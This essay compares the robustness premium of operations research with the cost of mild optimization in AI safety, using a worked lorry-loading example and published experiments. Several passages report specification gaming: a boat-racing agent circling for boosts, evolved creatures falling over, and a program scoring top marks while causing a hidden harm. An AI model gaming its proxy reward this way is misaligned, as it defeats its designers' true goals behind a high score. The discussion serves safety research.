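# Robustness premiums and the cost of mild optimization

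## Two ways of accepting less than the optimum

Optimization is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with choosing the best option from a set, as measured by a numerical score. The option with the highest score is not always the one to carry out, because the score and the data behind it can both be wrong. Two bodies of work therefore propose deliberately accepting a lower score. Robust optimization, from operations research, gives up some planned value so that a plan still works if the data are wrong. Mild optimization, from AI safety research, limits how hard a system pursues its goal in case the goal is incomplete. Operations researchers have measured for decades how much value robustness gives up, but hardly anyone has measured the equivalent loss for mild optimization, which raises the question of whether the robustness figures can help to estimate it.

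### Loading a lorry

A haulier has a lorry that can carry 10 tonnes, and four crates to choose from. Crate A weighs 6 tonnes and earns a fee of £900, B weighs 4 tonnes and earns £500, C weighs 3 tonnes and earns £400, and D weighs 2 tonnes and earns £150. The total fee is the *objective*, the quantity the haulier wants to make as large as possible. The 10-tonne limit is a *constraint*, a condition that every acceptable load must meet.

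The weights are estimates from the customers' paperwork. Setting every uncertain number to its best estimate gives the *nominal model*. The *nominal optimum* is the best decision, together with its value, if that model is exactly right. Here it is to load crates A and B, which weigh 10 tonnes together and earn £1,400. The next best load, A and C, weighs 9 tonnes and earns £1,300. An optimum is often exactly at the limit of a constraint, as this one is, and then a small error in the data can mean that the decision violates the constraint.

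Suppose that any crate may weigh up to 10% more than its paperwork states. That range of weights is an *uncertainty set*, the range of data (or, in some versions, of probability distributions) that a robust decision protects against. A robust constraint must hold for every value in the set. NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization*, an online reference page, expresses this by requiring the constraint to hold at the worst value in the set. The lorry's load must therefore stay within 10 tonnes even if every crate is 10% heavier than stated. Crates A and B could reach 11 tonnes, so they fail. Crates A and C could reach only 9.9 tonnes, so they pass, and no other load that passes earns more.

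The haulier who loads A and C gives up £100 of planned fees, about 7%. This loss is the *robustness premium*, which operations researchers call the price of robustness. Calculating it requires only a range for each weight, whereas stochastic optimization, an older approach to uncertain data, starts from a probability for each possible weight.

### A goal with something missing

Now suppose the weights are exact, but crate A holds a solvent that leaks and taints the trailer, and cleaning costs the haulier £2,000. The planning program includes the fees but nothing about solvents. The total fee is a *proxy objective*, the written objective that a system optimizes. The *true objective* is what the designers want, including whatever the proxy leaves out. The £2,000 is a *hidden cost*, a harm that counts in the true objective but is missing from the proxy. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating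 Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) writes true performance as the sum of an explicit reward and an implicit reward that nobody wrote down.

Crates A and B earn £1,400 by the proxy and lose £600 by the true objective. The robust load, A and C, protects against heavy crates but not against solvent, and it loses £700.

The program picks crate A because it pays £150 a tonne, more than any other crate, perhaps because other hauliers refuse it. If so, a search for high fees leads straight to the harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a proxy can track human judgement closely in normal situations and still reliably diverge from it once a system optimizes the proxy. Carey's collection of cases includes an AI agent that learned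 by trial and error to play a boat-racing game. It got its highest score by travelling in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, without completing the race. In another case, simulated creatures were evolved to walk fast, but they grew long legs and fell over, which scored well on speed.

*Mild optimization* is any method that deliberately limits how hard a system optimizes its proxy objective. Two contributors to the forum LessWrong, plex and TurnTrout (2020), describe it as an approach for mitigating Goodhart's law. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, uses the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a hard optimizer keeps working because more resources can always raise the probability that the car is pink, for example from 0.999 to 0.9999.

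The oldest and simplest form is *satisficing*, which means accepting any option whose value reaches a set threshold, the *aspiration level*. If the haulier sets the level at £1,000, four loads qualify: A with B, A with C, A with D, and B with C and D. Three of the four contain the solvent. Which of the four the program picks depends on its search order, which satisficing does not specify. Arbital makes the same objection in general terms. An extreme plan also clears the threshold, so satisficing permits mild plans but does not ensure them. If a system can modify itself, becoming a maximizer may well be one of the acceptable options.

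Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter rule in 2016. It starts from a *base distribution* over actions that the designers consider acceptably safe, such as what people usually do. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best fraction *q* of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy objective. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, using the proxy to favour good outcomes and the base distribution to favour predictable ones.

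Suppose the haulier's dispatchers, who know about the solvent, have chosen from these four crates 100 times. They loaded B, C and D 48 times, B and C alone 50 times, and A and B twice by mistake. With *q* at one half, the quantilizer draws from the 50 best-paying of those loads, which are the two mistakes and the 48 loads of B, C and D. It sends out the solvent 4% of the time, twice the dispatchers' own rate, and earns £1,064 in fees on average. A smaller *q* raises both the fees and the risk. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful.

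### Nominal cost, realized cost and the worst case

We can measure the loss from each of these cautious choices in two ways, and confusing them causes most of the trouble in comparing robust with mild optimization. The *nominal cost* is the value given up relative to the nominal optimum, as scored by the nominal model. It is never negative, because no choice scores higher than the optimum under that model. The *realized cost* is the value given up relative to the unhedged decision, as scored by what actually happens or by the true objective. It is negative when the cautious choice does better than the unhedged one.

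Suppose every crate on the lorry is 5% heavier than its paperwork states. Crates A and B then weigh 10.5 tonnes, and at the weighbridge the driver has to unload crate B and pay a £200 fine, which leaves £700. Crates A and C weigh 9.45 tonnes and still earn £1,300.

| Cautious choice | What turns out to be true | Unhedged load (A, B) earns | Cautious choice earns | Nominal cost | Realized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
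| Robust load (A, C) | Weights as estimated | £1,400 | £1,300 | £100 | £100 |
| Robust load (A, C) | Every crate 5% heavier | £700 | £1,300 | £100 | −£600 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = ½ (average) | Fees are all that matters | £1,400 | £1,064 | £336 | £336 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = ½ (average) | Crate A costs £2,000 in cleaning | −£600 | £984 | £336 | −£1,584 |

The amounts come from an invented example, so the difference between £336 and £100 isn't meaningful, but the signs are. The load of A and C has a positive nominal cost in both of its rows but a negative realized cost in one of them.

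The table shows that the robustness premium and the cost of mild optimization both bring no benefit when nothing is wrong. The robust haulier is £100 poorer when the paperwork is right, and the quantilizing haulier is £336 poorer when the fee list is complete. The two differ in what may be wrong, the data in the first case and the goal in the second, and in whether anyone can observe the error. A weighbridge reveals a heavy crate within the hour, but on the day the solvent ruins the trailer, the program records £1,400, its best possible score.

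The remaining difference is whether caution leads to a choice that brings any benefit, and it may not. A satisficing program that happens to settle on crates A and D gives up £350 in fees and still taints the trailer if the solvent leaks. Its realized cost is £350 with or without a leak.

The *loss in the worst case* is a separate quantity. For the lorry, it is a load's largest shortfall from £1,400 anywhere in the uncertainty set, which is £700 for A and B and £100 for A and C. Robust optimization minimizes this loss regardless of how likely the bad case is. A haulier who cares about average earnings should prefer A and C only if the chance of an overweight load is above one in seven, because the cautious load gives up £100 for certain to avoid a possible loss of £700. With a hidden cost, the worst-case loss can be arbitrarily large unless we assume a limit on what the proxy leaves out.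 Quantilization gets its limit from the assumption that the base distribution is acceptably safe.

Outside a worked example, nobody knows the realized cost beforehand. The usual substitute is *out-of-sample value*, the value of a decision measured on data not used to choose it. The haulier could set the weight ranges from the spring's deliveries and score the candidate loads on the summer's. This works well for weights, because weighbridge tickets record them. It helps much less with a hidden cost, because the summer's fee list omits it too.

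### Optimizing inside verified bounds

The comparison matters in practice to AI researchers because several current proposals would let a powerful system optimize inside limits proved to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues call these proposals *guaranteed safe AI* and give them three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, at best a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the lorry, the world model would describe the crates and their possible weights, the specification would be the 10-tonne limit, and the verifier would prove that the program cannot choose a load that exceeds it.

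Errors in the world model are treated much like uncertain weights. Where people are too complex to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person, effectively an uncertainty set, and requiring the verifier to check the specification against every one. They also calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%.

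The specification is harder to protect. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when the system it applies to has strong optimization or planning abilities, which is another instance of Goodhart's law. A valid proof about axle weight does not cover solvent. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four conditions under which an accepted proof assures the safety of the deployed system. They include a sound verifier (one that accepts only genuine proofs) and an adequate link between the model used in the proof and the deployed system.

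Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimize it ends. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives an example: the probability that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must stay below one in 10,000. This is an aspiration level, so Arbital's objection to satisficing applies. A system can meet this threshold and still maximize its task score, and "harm" in the formula covers only what its drafters formalized.

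The programme has since changed in a way that makes the specification matter more. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann cancels the machine learning strand, moves its £18 million to verification tools and starts with cybersecurity. The programme's total budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the work of finding proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

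The size of the gap in a specification varies with the task. Dalrymple and colleagues point to machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and to DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Requirements like these fit in a short formula, so mild optimization would probably sacrifice some performance and protect against little. The gap is much larger for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because there is no agreed formula for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI tools to help by proposing specifications and criticizing drafts. That should narrow the gap, though it is hard to see how anyone would show that it had closed.

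A designer who suspects a gap can add mild optimization inside the verified bounds, but it then matters how much value this gives up. In Dalrymple's model of the choice facing rival AI developers, cooperation depends on money as well as safety. The guaranteed systems would have to yield more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI along the way, and finish the job in under 15 years. Any value lost to mild optimization would reduce that yield. Ammann now judges timely international agreement on such a workflow less likely, which makes the 5% figure somewhat less important. The size of the loss would still matter to the operator of a power grid. If quantilizing took 1% off the savings from an automated controller, the operator would hardly notice, but at 40% the operator might well switch quantilizing off and lose its protection.

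## What a robustness premium is and how large it is

To measure a robustness premium, operations researchers solve the same problem twice. They find the best plan for the estimated data, then the best plan that satisfies protected constraints. The premium is the difference between the two planned values, and it depends on how much protection they ask for.

### Protecting a constraint

A linear constraint has the form

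Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b

where xⱼ is the amount of item j in the plan, aⱼ is the estimated amount of a resource that one unit of j uses, and b is the amount available. For the lorry, xⱼ is 1 if crate j is on board and 0 if it is not, aⱼ is the weight in the paperwork, and b is 10 tonnes. Suppose that n of the coefficients aⱼ are uncertain, and that the true value of each may differ from the estimate by up to dⱼ in either direction.

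Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, replaced the usual inequalities with a requirement that one set contain another, so that a plan has to work for every combination of coefficients in a given range. When each coefficient has a range of its own, this amounts to adding every possible error to the load:

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

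The absolute value bars around xⱼ make every error count against the plan, even if xⱼ is negative. This rule, called full protection, excluded crates A and B. According to *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012), other researchers ignored the idea completely for over two decades, until the field restarted in about 1997.

Full protection is expensive because it prepares for all n errors reaching their limits at once, each in the harmful direction. With 200 independent errors, this practically never happens. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore let the planner choose a *budget of uncertainty*, Γ (gamma), which is the number of coefficients that may move to their limits at the same time. Their protected constraint is

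Σ aⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b

A budget of 0 gives the nominal constraint and a budget of n gives Soyster's. The budget need not be a whole number. At Γ = 2.5, the two largest errors count in full and half of the third-largest counts. With a budget of 1, crates A and C count as 9.6 tonnes on the lorry, because only the heavier crate's possible error of 0.6 tonnes enters the sum. Under full protection they count as 9.9 tonnes. The nominal weights of crates A and B already total exactly 10 tonnes, so any budget above zero rules that pair out and the haulier's premium is £100.

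Which errors are largest depends on the plan, so Bertsimas and Sim used linear programming duality to express their sum in a form a solver can handle. The sum of the Γ largest errors equals the smallest possible value of Γz + Σ pⱼ, where z and every pⱼ are at least zero and z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ|xⱼ| for every uncertain j. The solver can treat z and pⱼ as extra variables, so a linear problem stays linear. *Robust optimization – methodology and applications* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) gives the general result that the robust version of a linear program is itself a linear program whenever linear inequalities define the uncertainty set.

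If more than Γ coefficients move, the plan may fail. Bertsimas and Sim bound the probability of this. If the errors are independent and symmetric around the estimates, the plan violates the constraint with probability at most

exp(−Γ²/2n)

where exp(−y) means e raised to the power −y, which shrinks quickly as y grows, and n is the number of uncertain coefficients in that one constraint. Setting the bound to 1% and solving for Γ gives a budget of about 3.03√n.

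| Uncertain coefficients in the constraint (n) | Budget Γ for a 1% bound | Budget as a share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 96% |
| 29 | 16.3 | 56% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 96.0 | 10% |

The square root appears because independent errors partly cancel. Some items are heavier than their estimates and others are lighter, so the total error of n similar items typically grows with √n, while the worst case grows with n. A constraint with many uncertain coefficients therefore needs only a small share of full protection.

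This saving disappears if the errors move together. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, derive the same bound from more general principles and then drop the assumption of independence. Their bound for the budget set weakens to exp(−Γ²/2n²), which is still about 61% even at Γ = n. Full protection still works, because it covers every combination of errors within the ranges, but a smaller budget has almost no guarantee. A haulier whose scale reads 5% light has this problem, because the recorded weight of every crate is too low.

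### The 2004 experiments

Bertsimas and Sim tested the budget on a knapsack problem, in which a program chooses from 200 items to get the highest total value within a weight limit. The true weight of each item could be up to 10% above or below its estimate. The nominal optimum was worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this value by 5.5%. A budget that kept the probability of an overweight load to at most 0.57% reduced it by 1.54%, or about 86 units.

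The 0.57% comes from a sharper bound in the same paper. The exponential formula gives 3.4% for that run's budget of 36.8. Under either bound, the first part of the protection lowers the value much less than the rest. A nominal load uses nearly all of the capacity, so symmetric errors make it overweight about half the time. Reducing that chance to below 0.6% lowers the value by 1.54%, and eliminating it lowers the value by another 4%.

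A fully protected load must fit even if every item is 10% heavier, so its estimated weight can be at most 1/1.1 of the limit, a cut of about 9%. The full premium, measured as lost value, is smaller than that because the program drops the items that are worth least for their weight. Readers can experiment with a smaller version using RSOME's *Robust/Robustness Knapsack*, a page of Python code for 50 items with 20% errors, which counts overweight loads across 20,000 simulated sets of weights.

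The second experiment built a portfolio from 150 stocks with uncertain returns. A return of 1.200 means that each unit of money grows to 1.200 units. With a budget of 0, the program puts everything into the stock with the highest expected return, because it maximizes only expected return. Raising the budget from 0 to 20 reduced the expected return from 1.200 to 1.168 and raised the lowest return in the simulations from 0.911 to 1.125. The lowest return rose because the money was spread over many more than 20 stocks, so 20 bad returns could damage only part of the portfolio, rather than one bad return damaging all of it.

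This premium is a larger percentage of the expected profit than of the final sum. A fall from 1.200 to 1.168 is 2.7% of the final sum, but it lowers the expected profit from 0.200 to 0.168, which is 16%. Anyone who applies a premium to another problem needs to know which percentage it is.

The third problem was PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. It belongs to NETLIB, a public library of test problems, many of them from real applications. Bertsimas and Sim let the uncertain coefficients vary by up to 2%, and full protection made the optimal value 7.11% worse than the nominal value.

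### How nominal plans fail

PILOT4 was already well known in robust optimization for how badly its nominal solution fails. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 problems from the NETLIB library. The library does not record which coefficients are uncertain, so they judged by appearance. They assumed that a coefficient such as 8.598819, which looks like a measurement or a forecast, is not known to seven digits. They treated fractions with denominators of 100 or less as exact, along with every coefficient in an equality constraint. Then they changed the uncertain coefficients at random by 0.01% and checked whether the nominal solutions still satisfied the constraints.

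*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports that in 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of that constraint's right-hand side, b. The violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in PILOT4.

The book prints one PILOT4 constraint in full, number 372, which shows how such small errors cause large violations. The constraint requires one quantity to exceed a sum of others by at least 23.4. In the nominal solution, the first quantity is about 104,958 and the sum is about 104,935, so the constraint holds with no margin. If every uncertain coefficient is off by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the sum grows by 105. The shortfall is then about 4.5 times the required 23.4, which is the 450% that the book reports. (The 2002 article gives the error behind this figure as 0.01%, but the arithmetic works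 only with 0.1%.) With random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violates the constraint half the time, and the shortfall exceeds 150% of the required 23.4 with probability 0.18.

These percentages are so large partly because b is small. A shortfall of 105 is only a thousandth of the quantities involved, and an operator who could buy a little extra at the last minute might repair the plan cheaply. The book rules this out by assuming that constraints are hard, meaning the planner cannot tolerate any violation within the uncertainty set. Nemirovski warns that small adjustments cannot always rescue a nominal solution.

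Adjustment is harder in two engineering examples from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 article. In one, they designed an antenna from 40 concentric rings to keep the signal close to 1 in the wanted directions and as weak as possible elsewhere. The nominal design had an unwanted signal of at most 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the ring settings, the unwanted signal rose to between 97 and 536 across 100 simulated antennas. The other example was a truss, a frame of thin bars, designed to be as rigid as possible under a given load. A stray load only 1% of the planned size made the nominal truss deform 17 times as much as it did under the planned load.

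Nobody could carry out a nominal optimum of this kind, so the premium compares the robust plan with a value that was never achievable. The NETLIB study found severe failures in about one problem in seven, based on a guess about which numbers were uncertain.

### Why the premiums differ

In the NETLIB study, protecting against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%, including for PILOT4. Bertsimas and Sim reported a 7.11% loss for PILOT4, which is consistent with this result because they allowed errors 20 times as large.

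| Problem | Protection | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Truss | Stray loads of up to 10% of the planned load | 0.24% |
| NETLIB problems | Errors of 0.1% | At most 1% |
| Knapsack | Errors of 10%, violation bound of 0.57% | 1.54% |
| Portfolio | Budget of 20 out of 150 stocks | 2.7% of the final sum |
| Knapsack | Errors of 10%, full protection | 5.5% |
| PILOT4 | Errors of 2%, full protection | 7.11% |
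| Antenna | Errors of 0.1%, ellipsoidal set | Unwanted signal 3.6 times as strong |
| Antenna | Errors of 0.1%, full protection | Unwanted signal 6 times as strong |

Error size explains only part of the variation. PILOT4's errors are a fifth as large as the knapsack's, yet full protection has a larger premium. Constraint 372 illustrates a possible reason: a 2% error in a sum of 104,935 is about 2,100, or 90 times the required surplus of 23.4. When a constraint depends on a small difference between large quantities, even a modest error requires a large reserve.

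The number of uncertain coefficients in a constraint also matters, because it determines how much a budget can reduce the premium. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29. By the exponential bound, limiting the chance of violation to 1% requires a budget that covers more than half of the coefficients in a constraint with 29, but only about a fifth in one with 200, as in the knapsack problem. A budget can therefore give the knapsack problem most of its protection at a fraction of the full premium, which it cannot do for PILOT4.

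Even a count of 29 can overstate how much the errors average out. Constraint 372 has 27 uncertain coefficients, but the nominal solution sets 20 of the corresponding variables to zero. One of the remaining seven terms makes up just over half of the sum. If the seven errors are independent, the spread of the total error is about 58% of what it would be if they all moved together, the same as for three equal terms. For 200 equal terms, that figure would be 7%.

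Partial protection can lower the premium when errors average out, as they do in the antenna problem. An *ellipsoidal* uncertainty set has rounded corners, and like the budget it leaves out the cases in which every error is at its worst. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the total error rather than the sum of all the possible errors. The unwanted signal of the error-free antenna rises from 0.018 to 0.110 with full protection, but only to 0.065 with the ellipsoidal set. Each design's signal stayed almost the same when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated errors of 0.1%. In the NETLIB problems, by contrast, the two kinds of protection gave fairly similar results.

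Premiums also depend on whether a safer plan exists that is nearly as good as the nominal optimum. The truss has one, a robust design that gives only 0.24% more under the planned load and stays almost as rigid under every stray load in the uncertainty set. The antenna has no such alternative, at least by the measure its designers chose. Its robust design raises the unwanted signal sixfold, to 0.110, though many users would accept that level because the signal in the wanted directions is close to 1. We cannot infer the premium for a new problem from the size of its errors alone, and an average over the problems in the table would help very little.

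### Lost even when the model is right

Every premium in the table is a nominal cost, so the planner incurs it even when the estimates are right, as the haulier did with the £100. If all 200 knapsack items weigh exactly as estimated, the protected load is still worth 1.54% less than the nominal one. Whether a robust plan makes up for its premium depends on its out-of-sample value, which researchers have to measure separately.

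These studies also take the objective as known. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that this loses no generality, because a planner can move an uncertain objective into the constraints. The planner maximizes a new variable t and requires the plan's value to be at least t for all data in the uncertainty set. The portfolio experiment handles its uncertain returns this way, maximizing a level that the portfolio's return should reach even if up to Γ stocks do badly.

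An uncertainty set protects against wrong numbers in the objective, but not against a missing term. Nemirovski distinguishes the *data* of a linear program (the values of its coefficients) from its *structure* (the number of variables and constraints). The uncertainty set describes what is unknown about the data. The designer still has to decide what the objective includes and which of its coefficients may vary.

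In the lorry example, if the haulier suspects that crate A might leak and cause up to £2,000 in cleaning costs, the crate could contribute anywhere from −£1,100 to £900. The robust choice is then to load B, C and D, which earn £1,050 and stay within 10 tonnes even if every crate is 10% heavier than stated. If nobody suspects a leak, the planning program treats crate A's £900 fee as exact and loads A and C. A larger budget Γ would not change this, because Γ counts only the coefficients that someone has marked as uncertain.

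## When a robustness premium is recovered

A planner recovers a robustness premium when the robust plan turns out better than the plan it replaced. This can happen when the robust plan avoids a serious failure, or when the other plan looked best only because its value was overestimated. In other cases, the robust plan only makes results steadier, and researchers disagree about how much that is worth.

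### Avoided failures

In their knapsack problem, Bertsimas and Sim gave up 86 units of value to cut the chance of an overweight load from about half to at most 0.57%. If every overweight load brings a fixed penalty, this protection lowers the chance of incurring it by about 49 percentage points. The protection is therefore worthwhile on average if the penalty is more than 86 ÷ 0.494, or about 174 units. That is only 3% of the load's value, and a fine plus a second trip could easily cost that much.

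Full protection costs another 222 units and removes the remaining 0.57% chance. It recovers those units on average only if the penalty is at least 222 ÷ 0.0057, or about 39,000 units, seven times the value of the load. A fine would probably not be that large, but the damage from a collapsed bridge might be.

Power grid operators make a similar decision every day. In a problem called *unit commitment*, they choose which power stations to start without knowing exactly how much electricity customers will use. If they start too few, they may have to buy expensive power at short notice or cut some customers off. In *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015) developed a robust schedule that adapts as information arrives. They tested it on a standard 118-node network and a real 2,736-node power system. They report that it can significantly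 outperform both a nominal schedule and an older robust one, in operating cost as well as reliability.

ISO New England, which runs the region's grid, credits an earlier robust method with greater reliability and sizable savings, and announced that it was putting the method into practice. This report and the 2015 paper aren't independent, because Litvinov and Zheng, two of the ISO New England staff who developed the earlier method, also co-wrote the paper. The 2015 comparison was also computational. A grid can follow only one schedule on a given day, so nobody observes what the rejected schedule would have cost.

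### The optimizer's curse

A plan can satisfy every constraint and still earn less than expected. Suppose a planner compares ten equally good options, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate. The highest of ten such errors is 1.54 on average, so the chosen option earns, on average, that much less than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The average shortfall grows slowly with the number of options, from 0.56 for two to 2.51 for 100.

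The overestimate shrinks if some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were equal distances apart, again with errors of standard deviation 1. Their program contained a mistake, and in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) they published new figures:

| Distance between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
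|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the original paper, the overestimate was 0.22 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 2, so the effect is more persistent than it first appeared.

A planner can overestimate an option without losing value by choosing it. At a distance of 0, the chosen option earns on average 0.85 less than the planner estimated, but the planner loses nothing because the other two options would have earned the same. At a distance of 1, the planner makes the wrong choice 27% of the time and loses 1 or 2 units each time, so the average loss is between 0.27 and 0.54. No form of caution could recover more than that here.

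### Caution has to change the choice

A planner can avoid the disappointment without earning any more. A haulier who discounts every estimated fee by 10% expects £1,260 from crates A and B instead of £1,400, but still loads the same crates. Caution raises earnings only if it changes the planner's choice, which requires discounting some options more than others.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how good options of this kind usually are. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the corrected value is

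m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

where m is the mean of the prior, s is its standard deviation, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. A larger error moves the corrected value further from the estimate and closer to m.

Take a prior with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, and two options with estimates of very different quality:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
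| Estimate | 10 | 11 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 4 |
| Weight on the estimate, s² / (s² + e²) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Corrected value | 9.6 | 8.6 |

A planner who trusts the estimates chooses B, while one who corrects them chooses A. Choosing A gives up 1 in estimated value, because A's estimate is 10 and B's is 11. But it raises realized value by 1 on average, because A's corrected value is 9.6 and B's is 8.6. If the two errors are independent, A is truly better with a probability of 69%, and in the other 31% of cases the planner would have done better with B.

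If both errors had a standard deviation of 2, the corrected values would be 9 and 9.5. The planner would still choose B, so the correction would have no nominal cost and no realized gain. It would only lower the forecast from 11 to 9.5.

The gain also depends on the prior. If the true values of such options varied more widely, B's high estimate would be easier to believe, and B has the higher corrected value once s exceeds about 5.4. B also has the higher corrected value if s stays at 2 but the average option is worth more than about 9.7. Planners can estimate a prior from all the options they are comparing, which is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a similar paper published a year later.

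Robust optimization uses no prior and judges each option by its worst plausible value. If that value is two standard deviations below the estimate, A is worth 8 and B is worth 3, so the robust planner also chooses A and has the same expected gain. But if B's estimate were 18 and the planner deducted three standard deviations, A would be worth 7 and B 6. The planner would still choose A, although the corrected values would be 9.6 for A and 10 for B. This choice would have a nominal cost of 8 and an expected realized cost of 0.4.

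### Protecting against nearby distributions

A planner with records of past results can use them in place of separate estimates. *Empirical optimization* chooses the decision with the highest average reward in the records, as if past frequencies were the true probabilities. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) protects the decision against other probability distributions that are close to the records. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study a version that scores each decision x by

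the minimum over Q of { average of f(x, Y) under Q + (1/δ) × distance of Q from the records }

Here f(x, Y) is the reward from decision x when the outcome is Y. We can think of an opponent who chooses the distribution Q to make the average reward low, but who incurs a penalty for moving Q away from the records. The number δ (delta) sets the amount of protection. As δ approaches 0, the penalty becomes too large for any move to be worthwhile, which leaves plain empirical optimization. A larger δ reduces the penalty and makes the planner's choice more cautious.

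Suppose a haulier must choose between two contracts. The first earned £6,000 a month in half of the past months and £14,000 in the other half, an average of £10,000. The second earned £8,500 a month in half of them and £10,500 in the rest, an average of £9,500. Using empirical optimization, the haulier chooses the first.

Now let δ be 0.1 and measure distance by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the first contract, the opponent's best move is to raise the share of bad months from 50% to 69%. The average falls to 8.48, the penalty for this shift adds 0.74, and the contract scores 9.22. The second contract scores 9.45 because its bad months are not much worse than its good ones. DRO therefore selects the second contract, at a nominal cost of 0.5, or £500 a month.

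When δ is small, this score is almost the same as

average − (δ/2) × variance

where the variance is the average squared distance of the reward from its mean. The variances of the two contracts are 16 and 1, so the shortcut gives 9.2 and 9.45. Other measures of distance change the multiplier in front of the variance. In each case a small amount of distributional robustness works as a penalty on uneven rewards.

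### A large change in variance and a small one in the mean

Gotoh and colleagues calculated how this penalty affects rewards on new data, assuming that the reward is a smooth, concave function of the decision (one that curves downward). At the decision with the highest average reward, the curve is flat, so a small step away lowers the average by an amount proportional to δ². The variance usually has a slope there, so the same step reduces it by an amount proportional to δ. Halving δ keeps about half of the reduction in variance but only a quarter of the loss in average reward.

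Caution can also raise the mean reward. When records are limited, the decision varies with which results happened to be recorded. This variation lowers the mean, because the reward curve has a peak and a miss in either direction reduces the reward. Caution sometimes reduces the variation and so raises the mean, but its effect can also be negative. The change in the mean is proportional to δ/n, where n is the number of records, so it disappears as records accumulate.

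Gotoh and colleagues estimated the size of these effects in two problems. In the first, they used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, to diagnose breast cancer from 569 samples with ten measurements each. The reward was the log-likelihood, which scores how well the predicted probabilities match the actual diagnoses. In the second, they chose a portfolio of ten industry funds using only 50 months of returns, deliberately few so that the model would be poor. The reward was a utility function that rises with the return and weights losses more heavily than equal gains.

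| Problem | δ | Change in mean reward | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.2 | 1.1% better | 33% lower |
| Logistic regression | 0.4 | About the same | Almost 40% lower |
| Portfolio | 3 | 0.07% worse | 42% lower |

No setting of δ improved the mean reward in the portfolio problem. A loss of 0.07% of expected utility is hard to interpret directly, but if returns enter this utility function as decimals, it is equivalent to losing about 0.07 percentage points of monthly return with certainty. That is about 0.8 points a year, which many investors would notice.

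The figures in the table are *bootstrap* estimates. Gotoh and colleagues drew new data sets at random from the original records, chose a decision on each one and scored it on the original records. This method measures how much a decision depends on which records happened to be sampled. It cannot measure what happens when conditions change, because every data set it uses contains only the original records.

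They therefore also tested the portfolios on real returns from later years. They chose each portfolio using returns from April 1968 to June 1972 and scored it on three later periods of 50 months, the last of which ended in March 1985. In all three periods, both the mean utility and the variance fell as δ rose from zero, so robustness made the results steadier but the premium was never recovered in average utility. However, 50 months is very little data for estimating how ten funds move together.

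The same experiment included much more cautious portfolios. Many researchers choose an uncertainty set that contains the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% probability. In the portfolio problem, these levels correspond to δ values of 55, 58 and 63, whereas Gotoh and colleagues judged from bootstrap estimates that a value between 2 and 5 was reasonable. The high-confidence portfolios had low variance on the later returns, but their expected utility was substantially lower. A planner who picks 95% out of habit may therefore accept a far larger premium than the problem justifies.

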